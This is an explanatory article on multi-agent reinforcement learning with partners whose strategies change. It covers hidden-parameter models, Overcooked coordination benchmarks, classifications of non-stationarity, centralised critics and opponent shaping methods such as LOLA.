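# Adapting to human partners whose strategies change: drift, new partners and non-stationarity in multi-agent learning

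## What makes a partner non-stationary?

Multi-agent learning is the part of machine learning that studies agents that learn while other agents, which may be programs or people, act in the same environment. If those other agents change how they act, an agent that had learned to work well with them can start to do badly, even though its task and surroundings are the same as before. This problem is called non-stationarity. Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues (2017), in *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments*, treat it as what distinguishes learning among other agents from learning alone.

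A factory robot may work for a month beside someone who gets faster, tires of a routine, or starts to anticipate the robot's moves. Then the shift changes and a different worker takes over. The robot has to keep coordinating through both kinds of change. Here the robot is the ego agent (the agent whose behaviour a designer controls), and each worker is its partner (the other agent, human or artificial, in a task where both gain from coordinating).

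### The partner as part of the environment

Most of the theory starts from the Markov decision process, or MDP, which models a single agent acting step by step. An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function $T(s' \mid s, a)$ that gives the probability of each next state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, and a reward function $R$ that scores each step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. In reinforcement learning, the agent searches for a good policy by trial and error, shifting towards actions that bring more reward. It tries to maximise the value of each state, which is the expected sum of future rewards, with each later step discounted by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1.

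The usual guarantees assume that the MDP is stationary, meaning that $T$ and $R$ stay the same over time. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, keeps a running estimate of each action's long-run reward in each state, and these estimates provably converge if the agent tries every action in every state often enough. If $T$ or $R$ changes halfway through, the first half of the agent's experience describes a different problem.

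A stochastic game extends the MDP to several agents. Everyone picks an action, and the next state and the rewards depend on all of the actions together. Write $\pi$ for the ego agent's policy, $\mu$ for the partner's, and $a$ and $b$ for their actions. The ego agent's value is then

$$V^{\pi,\mu}(s)=\sum_{a}\pi(a\mid s)\sum_{b}\mu(b\mid s)\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a,b)\,\bigl[R(s,a,b,s')+\gamma V^{\pi,\mu}(s')\bigr].$$

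The sum over $b$ is an expectation over the partner's policy. The ego agent has no say in $\mu$, so one can work out that sum first and fold the result into the environment:

$$T_\mu(s'\mid s,a)=\sum_b \mu(b\mid s)\,T(s'\mid s,a,b),\qquad R_\mu(s,a)=\sum_b \mu(b\mid s)\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a,b)\,R(s,a,b,s').$$

The result is a single-agent MDP. As long as $\mu$ stays fixed, so do $T_\mu$ and $R_\mu$, and single-agent algorithms suffice. When $\mu$ changes, the ego agent generally faces different transitions or rewards, even though $T$ and $R$ have not changed. The best response to the other agent's policy $\mu$ is the policy with the highest value against it, $\arg\max_\pi V^{\pi,\mu}$. Because this depends on $\mu$, there is generally no single policy that stays optimal for the ego agent as $\mu$ changes.

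*Learning Latent Representations to Co-Adapt to Humans* (Parekh and Losey, 2022) shows the effect on a small scale with a tower-building task. A person and a robot arm face each other across a table, and in each round both choose a coloured block for their own tower. The robot's reward is higher the closer its choice is to the person's. The robot observes only its own position, movements and reward, never which block the person took.

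In a simplified case, there are three blocks, and the reward is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. If the person takes red 70% of the time, orange 20% and blue 10%, the robot earns an average of 0.7 per round by taking red, so its best response is to take red every time. If the person's habits then shift to 10% red, 80% orange and 10% blue, the old policy earns an average of 0.1 per round, while switching to orange would earn 0.8. A robot that averages over all its past experience will be slow to switch. After 100 rounds under the old habits, it needs 72 more before orange overtakes red in the averages, and this generously assumes that it learns after each round what reward each block would have given.

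### A fixed rule can look like a changing partner

Parekh and Losey simulated three kinds of people for this task. The independent person cycles through the blocks whatever the robot does. The competitive person takes the block farthest from the robot's last choice, and the collaborative person takes the block the robot chose last time. The collaborative person changes blocks as often as the robot does, but a robot that remembers its own last choice can match this person every round by repeating that choice.

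The repeated prisoner's dilemma provides a famous case of the same kind. In each round, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. *Multiagent learning in the presence of memory-bounded agents* (Chakraborty and Stone, 2013) uses payoffs of 3 each for mutual cooperation, 2 each for mutual defection, and 4 for a lone defector, which leaves the other player with 1. A player using the tit-for-tat strategy cooperates in the first round, then copies the other player's previous move.

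Suppose a learner that keeps no record of earlier rounds plays against tit-for-tat. It defects at random with probability $q$, so after the first round tit-for-tat also defects with probability $q$. On average, cooperating earns $3-2q$ and defecting earns $4-2q$. Defection looks better by 1 at every value of $q$, so the learner defects more and more. As it does, the payoff of both actions falls, until the learner always defects and earns 2 per round. In the learner's data, the partner seems to defect more and more often.

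If the learner remembers one round, the same tit-for-tat partner becomes stationary to it. The learner's state is now its own last move, and the partner always cooperates after the learner cooperates and defects after the learner defects. This is an ordinary MDP with two states. Always cooperating earns 3 per round, alternating earns 2.5 and always defecting earns 2, so the best response over a long game is to cooperate.

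Something similar happened with physical robots in an air-hockey experiment that the Stanford AI Lab describes. One robot learned to block shots from a second robot, which always aimed away from the spot where the first had last blocked. Trained with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, which assumes a fixed opponent, the first robot ended up guarding only its left side, where blocks also earned a bonus. The opponent's rule never changed, but it depended only on the previous round, which the learner's inputs did not include.

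Chakraborty and Stone generalise the point to any partner whose next move depends only on the last $K$ rounds. Treating the joint actions of those rounds as the state turns play against such a partner into an MDP. They illustrate this with rock-paper-scissors and $K=1$. Suppose the learner played rock and the partner played paper in the last round, and that after this pair of moves the partner plays rock with probability 0.25, paper with 0.25 and scissors with 0.5. If the learner now plays scissors, these are the probabilities of the three possible next states, with rewards of −1, 1 and 0. The learner does not know the probabilities at the start, but they stay fixed while it estimates them. Zhu and Lin (2026), in *Constant-Memory Strategies in Stochastic Games*, prove a matching result for games with many states: against a partner with a memory of $K$ steps, the ego agent always has a best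 response that needs at most $K$ steps of memory.

Tracking more rounds of history requires much more data, though. With three actions per player, there are 9 possible one-round histories and 6,561 four-round ones, and the learner has to see each of them often enough to estimate what follows. This method can't model a partner who reacts to the entire history, because each full history occurs only once in a single long game.

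Researchers disagree about whether to call tit-for-tat stationary. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues do, because its choice depends on past actions and not on the time index. Chakraborty and Stone call an agent stationary only if it draws from the same distribution of actions at every step, and Zhu and Lin use the word only for strategies without memory, so neither usage includes tit-for-tat. The disagreement is over what counts as part of the state, not how tit-for-tat behaves. It therefore seems best to define a partner as non-stationary for a given learner if the probabilities of the partner's actions still change over time after accounting for everything in the learner's state. On this definition, tit-for-tat is stationary for a learner that remembers the last round and non-stationary for one that does not. Similarly, a worker whose choice of blocks depends on tiredness would be stationary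 for a robot that could measure tiredness. Changes in a partner's action probabilities can be slow or abrupt, and researchers classify them by this and other features.

### Hidden parameters and latent strategies

Robots usually cannot measure a partner's tiredness or intentions. *Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes* (Doshi-Velez and Konidaris, 2013) models this kind of unobserved variable, though for objects rather than partners. In its example, an agent swings bats of different weights and lengths. The bats all obey the same mechanics and differ in only a few numbers, so the agent can reuse what it learned from earlier bats instead of learning each one from scratch.

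A hidden-parameter MDP is a family of MDPs that share their states and actions but differ in a parameter the agent cannot observe. In Doshi-Velez and Konidaris's 2013 version, the transition function is $T(s' \mid s, a, \theta)$, and $\theta$ is drawn from a prior distribution at the start of each task. Once $\theta$ has a value, the task is an ordinary MDP, so the agent has to estimate a few numbers and can then reuse what it learned before. They also assume that the reward function is the same for every task, that $\theta$ stays constant throughout a task, and that the agent can tell when a new task begins.

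Parekh and Losey replace the bat with a person. They write $z$ for the hidden parameter and let it alter both the transitions, $T(s' \mid s, a, z)$, and the rewards, $R(s, z)$. This $z$ is the latent strategy, a hidden description of how the partner behaves during one interaction. It plays the same role as $\mu$ in the equations above but takes only a few numbers, whereas $\mu$ requires a probability for every action in every state. In the tower task, $z$ can simply stand for the block that the person will take this round.

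The robot never observes $z$, but its rewards give it some information about $z$, and how much depends on the robot's own choice. For example, the robot and the person might each choose one of three blocks in a row, with a reward equal to minus the distance between their choices. If the robot chooses the leftmost block, its reward identifies the person's block exactly. If it chooses the middle block and the person chooses another, the reward is the same whether the person chose left or right.

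The 2013 formulation assumes that $z$ stays constant during a task, as a bat does during a swing, and that the agent can tell when $z$ changes, as it can when it picks up another bat. Both assumptions fit people badly, because a person may change strategy mid-task without notice. Parekh and Losey let $z$ change between interactions, by a rule called the latent dynamics, but hold it constant within each one. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) gives $z$ its own transition function, so that a partner can change strategy several times in one episode. The reduction to an ordinary MDP then holds only while $z$ stays constant.

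A partner whose strategy never changes can still be hard to respond to if the ego agent doesn't know what that strategy is. Zhu and Lin analyse an opponent who picks one of several fixed strategies before a match and sticks to it. They show that computing the best response is at least as hard as optimally solving a family of MDPs with an unobserved context, a problem that may have no general algorithm. The ego agent has to trade off actions that earn reward now against actions that reveal which strategy it faces. A human partner's strategy is usually both hidden and changing, and these are separate difficulties.

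### Overcooked and the unfamiliar partner

The tower task has one decision per round. For longer tasks, much of the research uses a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) introduced this version as a test of coordination. Two cooks share a small grid kitchen. At each timestep, a cook can move in one of four directions, wait, or interact with whatever is in front of it. The cooks put three onions in a pot, let the soup cook for 20 timesteps, tip it into a dish and serve it. Each delivery gives both players 20 points. In one of the five kitchens, the main danger is collision. In another, neither cook can make a soup alone. In a third, it is more efficient to pass onions across a counter than to carry them round, as a beginner would.

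Carroll and colleagues describe a coordination failure in a shared kitchen. The person stands near a cooked soup and a supply of dishes, while the agent faces a pot that still needs an onion. Because of the kitchen's layout, the best joint plan is for the person to add the onion and the agent to deliver the soup. The person, however, seems to be going for a dish. An agent that expects optimal play will also go for a dish, and nobody fetches the onion. The person's mistake hurts both players here, whereas in a competitive game an opponent's mistake can only help the agent.

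To address this, they applied the folding step from the equations above. They trained a model to imitate recorded human play, made it part of the kitchen environment's dynamics, and trained an agent with it using single-agent reinforcement learning. This agent did much better with a separate, held-out model of human play than agents trained with copies of themselves (self-play). It also did better with real people, but by a smaller margin. The imitation model stays frozen throughout, so the agent learns a best response to one fixed model of how people cook.

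In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) suspected that many agents score poorly with a new partner in this game because the partner's slightly different movements lead them into positions they have never seen. They kept self-play but started training episodes from states collected when independently trained agents played together. In the kitchen where neither cook can work alone, the gap between an agent's score with itself and its score with a stranger fell from 61 points to 8. In the counter-passing kitchen, it fell from 104 to 44. Much of what had looked like a failure to coordinate was therefore a lack of varied practice. Their new version of the game hides information from the players, and some of its kitchens require partners to form a convention during play. A convention is one of several workable ways to coordinate, and it succeeds only if both partners adopt it.

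Ad hoc teamwork and zero-shot coordination both concern partners who have never met. Research on ad hoc teamwork tries to design an agent that can cooperate with unfamiliar teammates without joint training or a protocol agreed in advance. Research on zero-shot coordination tries to train agents independently so that they coordinate well the first time they are put together. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) classes zero-shot coordination as the special case of ad hoc teamwork in which all agents have exactly the same reward.

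Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, distinguish their setting from ad hoc teamwork, in which an agent can usually learn about its teammates while they play. Their agents have no time to do that, and each can assume only that the other has prepared for the same situation. In their example, two strangers each pull one of ten levers and score a point if they pull the same one. If the levers are identical, they can only guess, and they match one time in ten. If one lever is worth 0.9 points instead of 1, both should pull it, because it is the only one that either can single out without prior agreement.

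Zero-shot coordination has improved quickly of late. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) had language models write Overcooked policies as programs, run them and revise them, then paired programs from separate runs. These programs beat the earlier methods on all six kitchens tested in the new version of the game. In the larger of the two kitchens that require a convention during play, the best model's programs averaged 218 points with each other, against 23 for the best earlier method. The partners in those Overcooked tests were other generated programs, not people. Such a program can adapt to its partner within a game, but it is still a fixed rule, like tit-for-tat, because its code is the same in every game. The tests therefore included no partner who returned a month later with different habits.

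## How is non-stationarity classified in multi-agent learning?

A worker who gets slightly faster every day and a worker who suddenly changes routine are both non-stationary, but a method that copes with one may fail with the other. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues therefore classify problems by how the other agent changes and what the learner can observe, and algorithms by how they respond to the change. They call every other agent an "opponent", even a cooperative one, and some of their category names use the word.

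### Rules, beliefs and best responses

Their framework starts with the other agent's policy-generating function, $\tau: H^t \to \Pi$, which takes a history of $t$ observations and returns a policy. An agent that never changes its policy has a $\tau$ that returns the same policy for every history. A learning algorithm such as Q-learning is also a $\tau$, because it returns the policy it has learned from the experience so far. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) similarly defines an agent's environment as the game together with everyone's policies and learning rules.

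The ego agent usually doesn't know the partner's $\tau$, so it holds a belief $\beta$ that assigns a probability to each candidate. This belief is harder to form when the two agents see different things, because the partner's $\tau$ takes the partner's own history as input. In the tower task, for example, the person remembers which blocks they took, but the robot never saw them. The robot has to estimate that history from its own rewards before it can judge which candidate fits.

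The last part is the influence function $\theta$, which groups beliefs that have the same best response. Suppose the tower robot faces one of two workers, neither of whom reacts to it. One has the old habits from the earlier example (70% red, 20% orange) and the other has the new ones (10% red, 80% orange). If the robot assigns probability $p$ to the first worker, it expects to earn $0.1+0.6p$ by taking red and $0.8-0.6p$ by taking orange. Red is better whenever $p$ is above 7/12, or about 0.58. A robot with $p=0.6$ should therefore act like one with $p=0.99$, so $\theta$ can reduce the belief to one of two values. The robot still has to store $p$, because it needs the exact number to update its belief after the next round.

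If an algorithm treats the partner as part of a fixed environment, its influence function $\theta$ has only one value. At the other extreme, $\theta$ can leave the belief unchanged, with no grouping. Groupings between these extremes can be exact, as in the tower example, or rough approximations that save computation.

### No, slow and abrupt adaptation

Hernandez-Leal and colleagues define three kinds of change by how far the other agent's policy moves from one round to the next:

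- No adaptation: $\tau(h^t)=\pi$ for every history $h^t$.
- Slow adaptation: there is a number $\epsilon$, much smaller than 1, such that $d(\tau(h^{t+1}),\tau(h^t))<\epsilon$ for every $t$.
- Abrupt adaptation: no such limit holds, and the agent may switch to a completely different policy in one step.

Here $d$ is a distance between policies. One option is the Manhattan distance, which adds up the absolute changes in all the probabilities.

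A player whose policy changes slowly can still end up far from its starting policy, because $\epsilon$ limits only the size of each step. Suppose a player in the repeated prisoner's dilemma cooperates with probability 0.25 and defects with probability 0.75, written (0.25, 0.75). Each round, the player moves 0.05 of probability from defecting to cooperating. The Manhattan distance between successive policies is then 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10, which counts as slow if $\epsilon$ is, say, 0.11. After 15 rounds the policy is (1, 0), and the player always cooperates. The distance between the first and last policies is 1.5, when the largest possible distance between two policies in this game is 2.

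It doesn't limit total movement either. If this player swings back and forth between the two policies for 1,000 rounds, the steps add up to about 100. A player who jumps once from (0.25, 0.75) to (1, 0) and otherwise stays put moves only 1.5 in total, but counts as abrupt. The second player is probably easier to work with, since a learner has to adapt only once.

Some researchers limit the total instead, with what they call a variation budget. Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, write it as

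$$B_N=\sum_{t=2}^{N}\bigl(\lVert P_t-P_{t-1}\rVert_\infty+\lVert R_t-R_{t-1}\rVert_\infty\bigr),$$

where $P_t$ and $R_t$ are the transition and reward functions at step $t$ and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_\infty$ takes the largest change in each. A small budget allows either many tiny changes or a few big ones.

A large change in another player's policy may leave the ego agent's best response unchanged. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs used earlier, defecting earns 1 more than cooperating against any player whose moves don't depend on the ego agent's. The ego agent should therefore defect throughout the 15-round drift, even as its average payoff rises from 2.5 to 4. In the tower task, by contrast, a worker who goes from 46% red and 44% orange to 44% red and 46% orange moves a distance of only 0.04, but the best response changes. Staying with red loses just 0.02 per round at first, though the loss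 grows if the drift continues.

The choice of distance also matters in tasks with many states. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues suggest averaging another measure, the Jensen–Shannon distance, over all states, which gives a number between 0 and 1. In a kitchen with 1,000 states, a cook who completely reverses what they do in one state would move this average by at most 0.001. But if that state is where the two cooks meet in a doorway, the change could make them collide every time.

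The survey also describes a finer list of patterns from research on concept drift, which studies prediction problems where the relationship between inputs and outputs changes over time. A change can be sudden, incremental (passing through intermediate stages), or gradual, which here means that the old and new patterns alternate until the new one takes over. Old patterns can also recur, and some apparent changes are outliers that require no adaptation. A worker who uses a new routine on some days and the old one on others would be gradual in this sense, but abrupt by the formal definition, because each switch is a jump.

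### Five ways to respond

Hernandez-Leal and colleagues sort algorithms into five categories and illustrate each with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Algorithms in the first category, "ignore", treat the other player as stationary. One example is fictitious play (1951), which counts the other player's past moves, treats their frequencies as a fixed mixed strategy (a set probability for each move), and plays the best response to that strategy.

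Against a player who keeps to (0.25, 0.75), fictitious play correctly learns to defect. If the player then switches to tit-for-tat, fictitious play gets stuck in mutual defection, like the learner without memory described earlier. More data doesn't solve this, because defecting is the best response to every mixed strategy in this game. The same method does eventually recover in the tower task, where the robot that averaged over its whole past took 72 rounds to move from red to orange.

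Algorithms in the "forget" category give recent experience more weight. If the tower robot counts only the last 20 rounds, it moves from red to orange after about 9 rounds instead of 72. But it also has less data to average over, so it will sometimes respond to changes that never happened. If a worker's habits stay fixed at 45% red, 35% orange and 20% blue, orange will outnumber red by chance in about a quarter of 20-round windows, compared with about an eighth of 100-round windows.

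*Multiagent learning using a variable learning rate* (Bowling and Veloso, 2002) varies the speed of learning according to a principle called "Win or Learn Fast" (WoLF). Its algorithm, WoLF-PHC (PHC stands for policy hill-climbing), estimates the value of each action as Q-learning does and shifts its policy towards the action with the highest estimate. It takes small steps when its current policy is doing better than the average of its past policies, and large steps when it is doing worse.

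Bowling and Veloso proved that WoLF learning converges in self-play for a restricted class of repeated matrix games. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues point out that WoLF-PHC loses its convergence guarantee if the other player uses a different method, as a person presumably would. A learner that forgets also has to relearn an old strategy if the other player goes back to it.

A designer who knows which strategies to expect can prepare for them, which the survey calls "respond to target opponents". In its example, the other player switches at random among tit-for-tat, Pavlov and Bully. Pavlov cooperates if both players made the same move in the last round and defects otherwise. Bully commits to the move that gives it the highest payoff after the other player responds, which in this game means always defecting. A hidden-mode MDP can represent this player with a small, fixed number of modes, each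 an ordinary MDP with its own best policy. The learner infers the current mode from what it observes.

The influence function simplifies this. Over a long game, steady cooperation earns 3 per round against both tit-for-tat and Pavlov, and no strategy earns more against either. The learner therefore only needs to distinguish these two from Bully, not from each other.

This method can fail if the other player switches to a strategy outside the learner's known set. Suppose it is tit-for-two-tats, which defects only after two defections in a row. While the learner cooperates, this player cooperates too, just as tit-for-tat would. The learner keeps cooperating and earns 3 per round, although it could earn 3.5 by alternating between defecting and cooperating. Its predictions are all correct, so it has no evidence that its set of strategies is incomplete.

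*Single-Agent Planning in a Multi-Agent System* (2025) continues the research on target opponents. It assumes that each of the other agents draws its strategy from a set of stationary policies, much like the opponent that Zhu and Lin analysed, and its method keeps a separate belief about each agent.

Algorithms that "learn opponent models" build a model of the other player from its behaviour, without starting from a list of possible strategies, and compute a policy from that model. If the player begins with Pavlov and later changes to tit-for-tat, the learner has to detect the switch and build a second model. Some of these algorithms store old models in case the player returns to an earlier strategy.

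These algorithms work only if the other player stays the same for long enough to model. Estimating a probability with a standard error of 0.05 can take about 100 rounds, but the drifting player described above went from mostly defecting to always cooperating in 15. The algorithms also don't account for the possibility that the other player is reasoning about the learner.

The last category, "theory of mind", allows for the other player modelling the ego agent too. Suppose the other player thinks that the ego agent uses some mixture of Bully, Pavlov and random play, which are the level-0 strategies. The other player's best response to them is level 1, and the ego agent then plays level 2, the best response to a mixture of levels 0 and 1. The designer has to choose the level-0 strategies in advance, and every higher level depends on that choice. Computation can also grow exponentially with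 the number of levels. In one well-known formulation, considering $M$ models at each of $\ell$ levels means solving on the order of $M^\ell$ planning problems with hidden states, or about 1,000 for ten models and three levels.

Hernandez-Leal and colleagues order the five categories by the sophistication of their assumptions, but a more sophisticated category doesn't always handle more change. Of the seven theory-of-mind entries in the survey's comparison of algorithms, five assume an opponent that doesn't adapt at all, and none allows abrupt changes, though several of the forgetting algorithms do. All seven theory-of-mind entries also require the learner to see the other agent's actions. For a robot that sees only its own rewards, as in the tower task, a simpler algorithm such as WoLF-PHC may be the only practical option.

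### Centralised training and its limits

*Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Papoudakis, Christianos and colleagues, 2019) reviews later remedies that use neural networks, focusing on the non-stationarity that arises while several agents train together. One major remedy is the centralised critic.

In an actor-critic algorithm, the actor chooses actions and the critic estimates how much reward they will bring. Training uses these estimates to adjust the actor. A centralised critic receives all the agents' observations and actions during training. The designer can discard it afterwards, since each actor needs only its own agent's observations.

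In the tower task, if the person takes red 70% of the time, a critic given only the robot's action learns that red is worth 0.7. When the person's habits shift and the true value drops to 0.1, its estimate stays wrong until it has enough new data. A centralised critic is also given the person's choice of block, so it learns that red is worth 1 if the person takes red and 0 otherwise, which remains true however often the person takes red.

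Papoudakis and colleagues write that each agent then perceives the environment as stationary. This is true in the tower task because each round is a single decision. In a longer task, the critic's estimates include future rewards, which depend on the other agents' later actions, so the estimates can still become wrong when those agents change their policies.

Centralised critics also make training noisier. While the person's habits stay the same, the ordinary critic always gives red a value of 0.7, but the centralised critic gives it 1 in some rounds and 0 in others. *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a trade-off in which centralised critics give steadier value estimates but noisier policy updates. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that if the critics use the agents' histories,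 both kinds give the same policy update on average, but the centralised critic's updates vary more. Critics that use the state instead of histories can also give biased updates. No type of critic was clearly best on all tasks.

The other remedies in the 2019 review differ in how much they need from the other agent. Self-play can train an agent against earlier versions of itself as well as the current one. Replay corrections give less weight to stored experience that no longer matches the other agents' behaviour. Opponent modelling adds a description of the other agent to the policy's input. In one design, the agent infers the other's goal by finding the goal that would make its own network choose the actions it observed. Learning-aware methods account for how the other agent will update its policy. Meta-learning searches for initial network weights that need only a few updates to adapt to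 the next version of an opponent. Agents can also learn to send each other messages.

| Remedy | What it needs from the other agent |
|---|---|
| Centralised critic | Observations and actions during training |
| Self-play | Nothing, since the opponents are copies of the agent |
| Replay correction | Past and current policies, if the weights are to be exact |
| Opponent modelling | Observations and usually actions, in some designs after training too |
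| Learning-aware methods | Network parameters |
| Meta-learning | Nothing, but training needs a supply of changing opponents |
| Learned communication | A compatible network, usually from joint training |

Most of these requirements are easy to meet in a simulation where one designer trains every agent. A human partner, however, has no network parameters to share, and a robot can't see everything the person sees. *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (2025) makes the same distinction between multi-agent reinforcement learning, which typically assumes control of all the agents, and ad hoc teamwork, which assumes control of only one.

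Even with full access during training, a centralised critic doesn't help an agent adapt to a partner who changes afterwards, because the critic is no longer used and the actor no longer learns. Papoudakis and colleagues note that none of the methods they review had been tested with agents joining or leaving. Hu, Hady and colleagues (2025) find in *Toward Adaptable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that centralised training still typically relies on a fixed set of agents and often struggles when that set changes at deployment.

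### What newer classifications add

In the same review, Hu and colleagues propose that researchers state what changes, when it changes, what adaptation they allow and what counts as success. They list "partner and convention shift" as a separate kind of change, in which a trained policy has to work with agents that trained independently or that it has never encountered. They also rank forms of adaptation from least to most demanding: reusing a policy as it is, conditioning it on new information such as the interaction history while keeping its weights fixed, training it further, and training a new policy from scratch.

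The 2017 categories don't distinguish agents by how long they take to adapt, which can matter a great deal in practice. Two robots might reach the same score with a new worker, one after watching ten rounds and the other after a night of retraining. Only the first would help a worker who is there for a single shift.

Run and Ding (2026) classify the changes faced by agents that adapt only through their interaction history. They sort these changes by source, pattern over time and how well the agent can observe them. An unannounced change of goal, for example, is "reward/abrupt/partial". Other patterns include gradual drift, recurring modes, periodic change and "expanding support", where something appears that was absent from the agent's earlier experience, as tit-for-two-tats was absent from the known set.

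Labelling observability separately helps to avoid a common confusion between using a signal and detecting a change. If a robot receives a signal whenever a new worker arrives, its success may show only that it can use the signal. Without the signal, it first has to notice the change from its results. Run and Ding also recommend testing any memory mechanism on two cases, one where the agent should discard old experience and one where it should recover it. Both tests are needed because an agent that uses only recent data can do well in the first case, and an agent that keeps everything can do well in the second.

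Run and Ding leave multi-agent adaptation out of their scope, so their sources of change do not include a change in a partner's policy. Such a change could be described as a change in transitions or rewards by treating the partner as part of the environment, as before, but that description does not show whether the partner or the machinery changed. *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the two as separate causes of non-stationarity. The distinction matters when a robot slows down because its partner is tired, since recalibrating the robot's arm would not help.

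These classifications also treat the replacement of a partner differently. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues suggest modelling an agent's arrival or departure as a switch in the environment, which puts a new worker in the same category as a familiar worker with a new routine. Hu and colleagues single out unfamiliar partners, but they ask whether a policy can coordinate with them rather than how a familiar partner changes over months.

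The main categories also don't distinguish changes by their cause. A policy-generating function can represent a person who changes in response to the robot, because its input history can include the robot's actions. But the labels "slow" and "abrupt" apply equally to a person who changes because of the robot and one who would have changed anyway. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues propose measuring how much non-stationarity an algorithm can tolerate and how much it induces in others, but they leave both measures to future work.

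## What happens when agents try to shape each other's learning?

If a robot's behaviour causes some of the changes in its partner's strategy, the designer can try to make those changes useful. Opponent shaping means choosing actions for their effect on how another agent learns. Most research on it uses games between self-interested programs, where shaping can lead to cooperation or exploitation.

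### Looking one learning step ahead

Let $\theta_1$ stand for the parameters of the ego agent's policy (the adjustable numbers that determine it) and $\theta_2$ for the other agent's. Each agent's value, $V_1$ or $V_2$, depends on both. A naive learner updates its parameters by

$$\theta_1 \leftarrow \theta_1+\delta\,\nabla_{\theta_1}V_1(\theta_1,\theta_2).$$

The gradient $\nabla_{\theta_1}V_1$ is the direction in which a small change in $\theta_1$ raises $V_1$ fastest if $\theta_2$ stays the same, and $\delta$ sets the size of the step. But if the other agent is learning too, $\theta_2$ changes in a way that depends partly on $\theta_1$, which the naive learner doesn't take into account.

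*Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) shows how this lowers payoffs in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Its payoffs are 4 lower than the ones used earlier, so mutual cooperation gives each agent −1 and mutual defection −2. Each policy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round, so both agents could have learned tit-for-tat. Instead, pairs of naive learners defected almost constantly, averaging −1.98 per round. A learner raises its own payoff by defecting a little more, unless the other agent's current policy already rewards cooperation. Neither learner takes into account that the other will then learn to cooperate less.

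In their alternative, Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), the ego agent maximises its value after the other agent's next learning step:

$$V_1(\theta_1,\theta_2+\Delta\theta_2),\qquad \Delta\theta_2=\eta\,\nabla_{\theta_2}V_2(\theta_1,\theta_2).$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size that the ego agent assumes the other uses. If the step is small, this value is approximately

$$V_1(\theta_1,\theta_2)+(\Delta\theta_2)^{\top}\nabla_{\theta_2}V_1(\theta_1,\theta_2).$$

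The added term is positive when the other agent's step helps the ego agent. Because $\Delta\theta_2$ depends on $\theta_1$, the ego agent can influence that step. Differentiating with respect to $\theta_1$, and ignoring the way $\nabla_{\theta_2}V_1$ itself depends on $\theta_1$, gives the LOLA update:

$$\theta_1 \leftarrow \theta_1+\delta\,\nabla_{\theta_1}V_1+\delta\eta\,(\nabla_{\theta_2}V_1)^{\top}\,\nabla_{\theta_1}\nabla_{\theta_2}V_2.$$

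This is the naive update plus a shaping term. In that term, $\nabla_{\theta_1}\nabla_{\theta_2}V_2$ measures how a change in the ego agent's policy would redirect the other agent's learning, and $\nabla_{\theta_2}V_1$ measures how much the ego agent would gain as a result.

For a simple case, let $\theta_1$ be how much faster a factory robot works than its most efficient speed, and $\theta_2$ how much faster than usual the worker beside it works. Suppose that

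$$V_1=-\tfrac12\theta_1^2+\theta_2,\qquad V_2=-\tfrac12(\theta_2-\theta_1)^2.$$

The robot gains reward when the worker speeds up but loses reward when it leaves its own efficient speed. The worker does best by matching the robot. A naive robot treats the worker's speed as fixed, and under that assumption going faster only lowers its reward. Its gradient is $-\theta_1$, so it settles at 0, the worker matches it, and the robot earns 0.

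For LOLA, both factors in the shaping term equal 1, so the update is $\delta(\eta-\theta_1)$ and the robot settles at $\theta_1=\eta$. If $\eta=0.5$, the robot settles at 0.5, the worker follows, and the robot earns $-0.125+0.5=0.375$.

The gain depends on a correct model of how the worker learns. If the worker ignores the robot and stays at 0, the robot earns −0.125. If the worker resents the pace and slows down to −0.5, it earns −0.625. The robot won't correct its mistake in either case, because its update here doesn't depend on what the worker does.

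LOLA also looks only one learning step ahead. If the worker eventually matches any speed, the robot earns $\theta_1-\tfrac12\theta_1^2$, which is highest at $\theta_1=1$, where it earns 0.5. LOLA stops halfway because the worker closes only half the gap in one step.

In the prisoner's dilemma, two LOLA agents averaged a reward of −1.06, close to full cooperation, and played tit-for-tat 81% of the time, compared with 21% for naive learners. Foerster and colleagues also tested LOLA in the Coin Game, where two players collect red and blue coins on a small grid. A player gains 1 point for taking any coin, but the other player loses 2 points if the coin was their colour. Naive learners took coins regardless of colour. LOLA agents took their own colour about 80% of the time when they had access to each other's parameters, but only about 60% when they had to estimate those parameters from observed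 moves.

The players in these games have conflicting interests. When two agents instead share one value function, as in Overcooked, $\nabla_{\theta_2}V_1$ equals $\nabla_{\theta_2}V_2$, so the shaping term disappears once the partner's gradient reaches zero. Shaping therefore gives such a pair no new solutions to converge to, but it can change which of several conventions they learn.

### When both agents try to shape

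A LOLA agent assumes the other agent is naive, which is wrong if the other agent also uses LOLA. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant", because each agent expects to shape the other without adapting in return.

When two agents try to shape each other's learning, both can do very badly, as in the game of Chicken. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) uses a version in which a driver who goes straight scores 1 if the other swerves, but each scores −100 if they crash. LOLA agents tended to go straight to teach the other driver to swerve. This worked against naive learners, but pairs of LOLA agents averaged −85.96.

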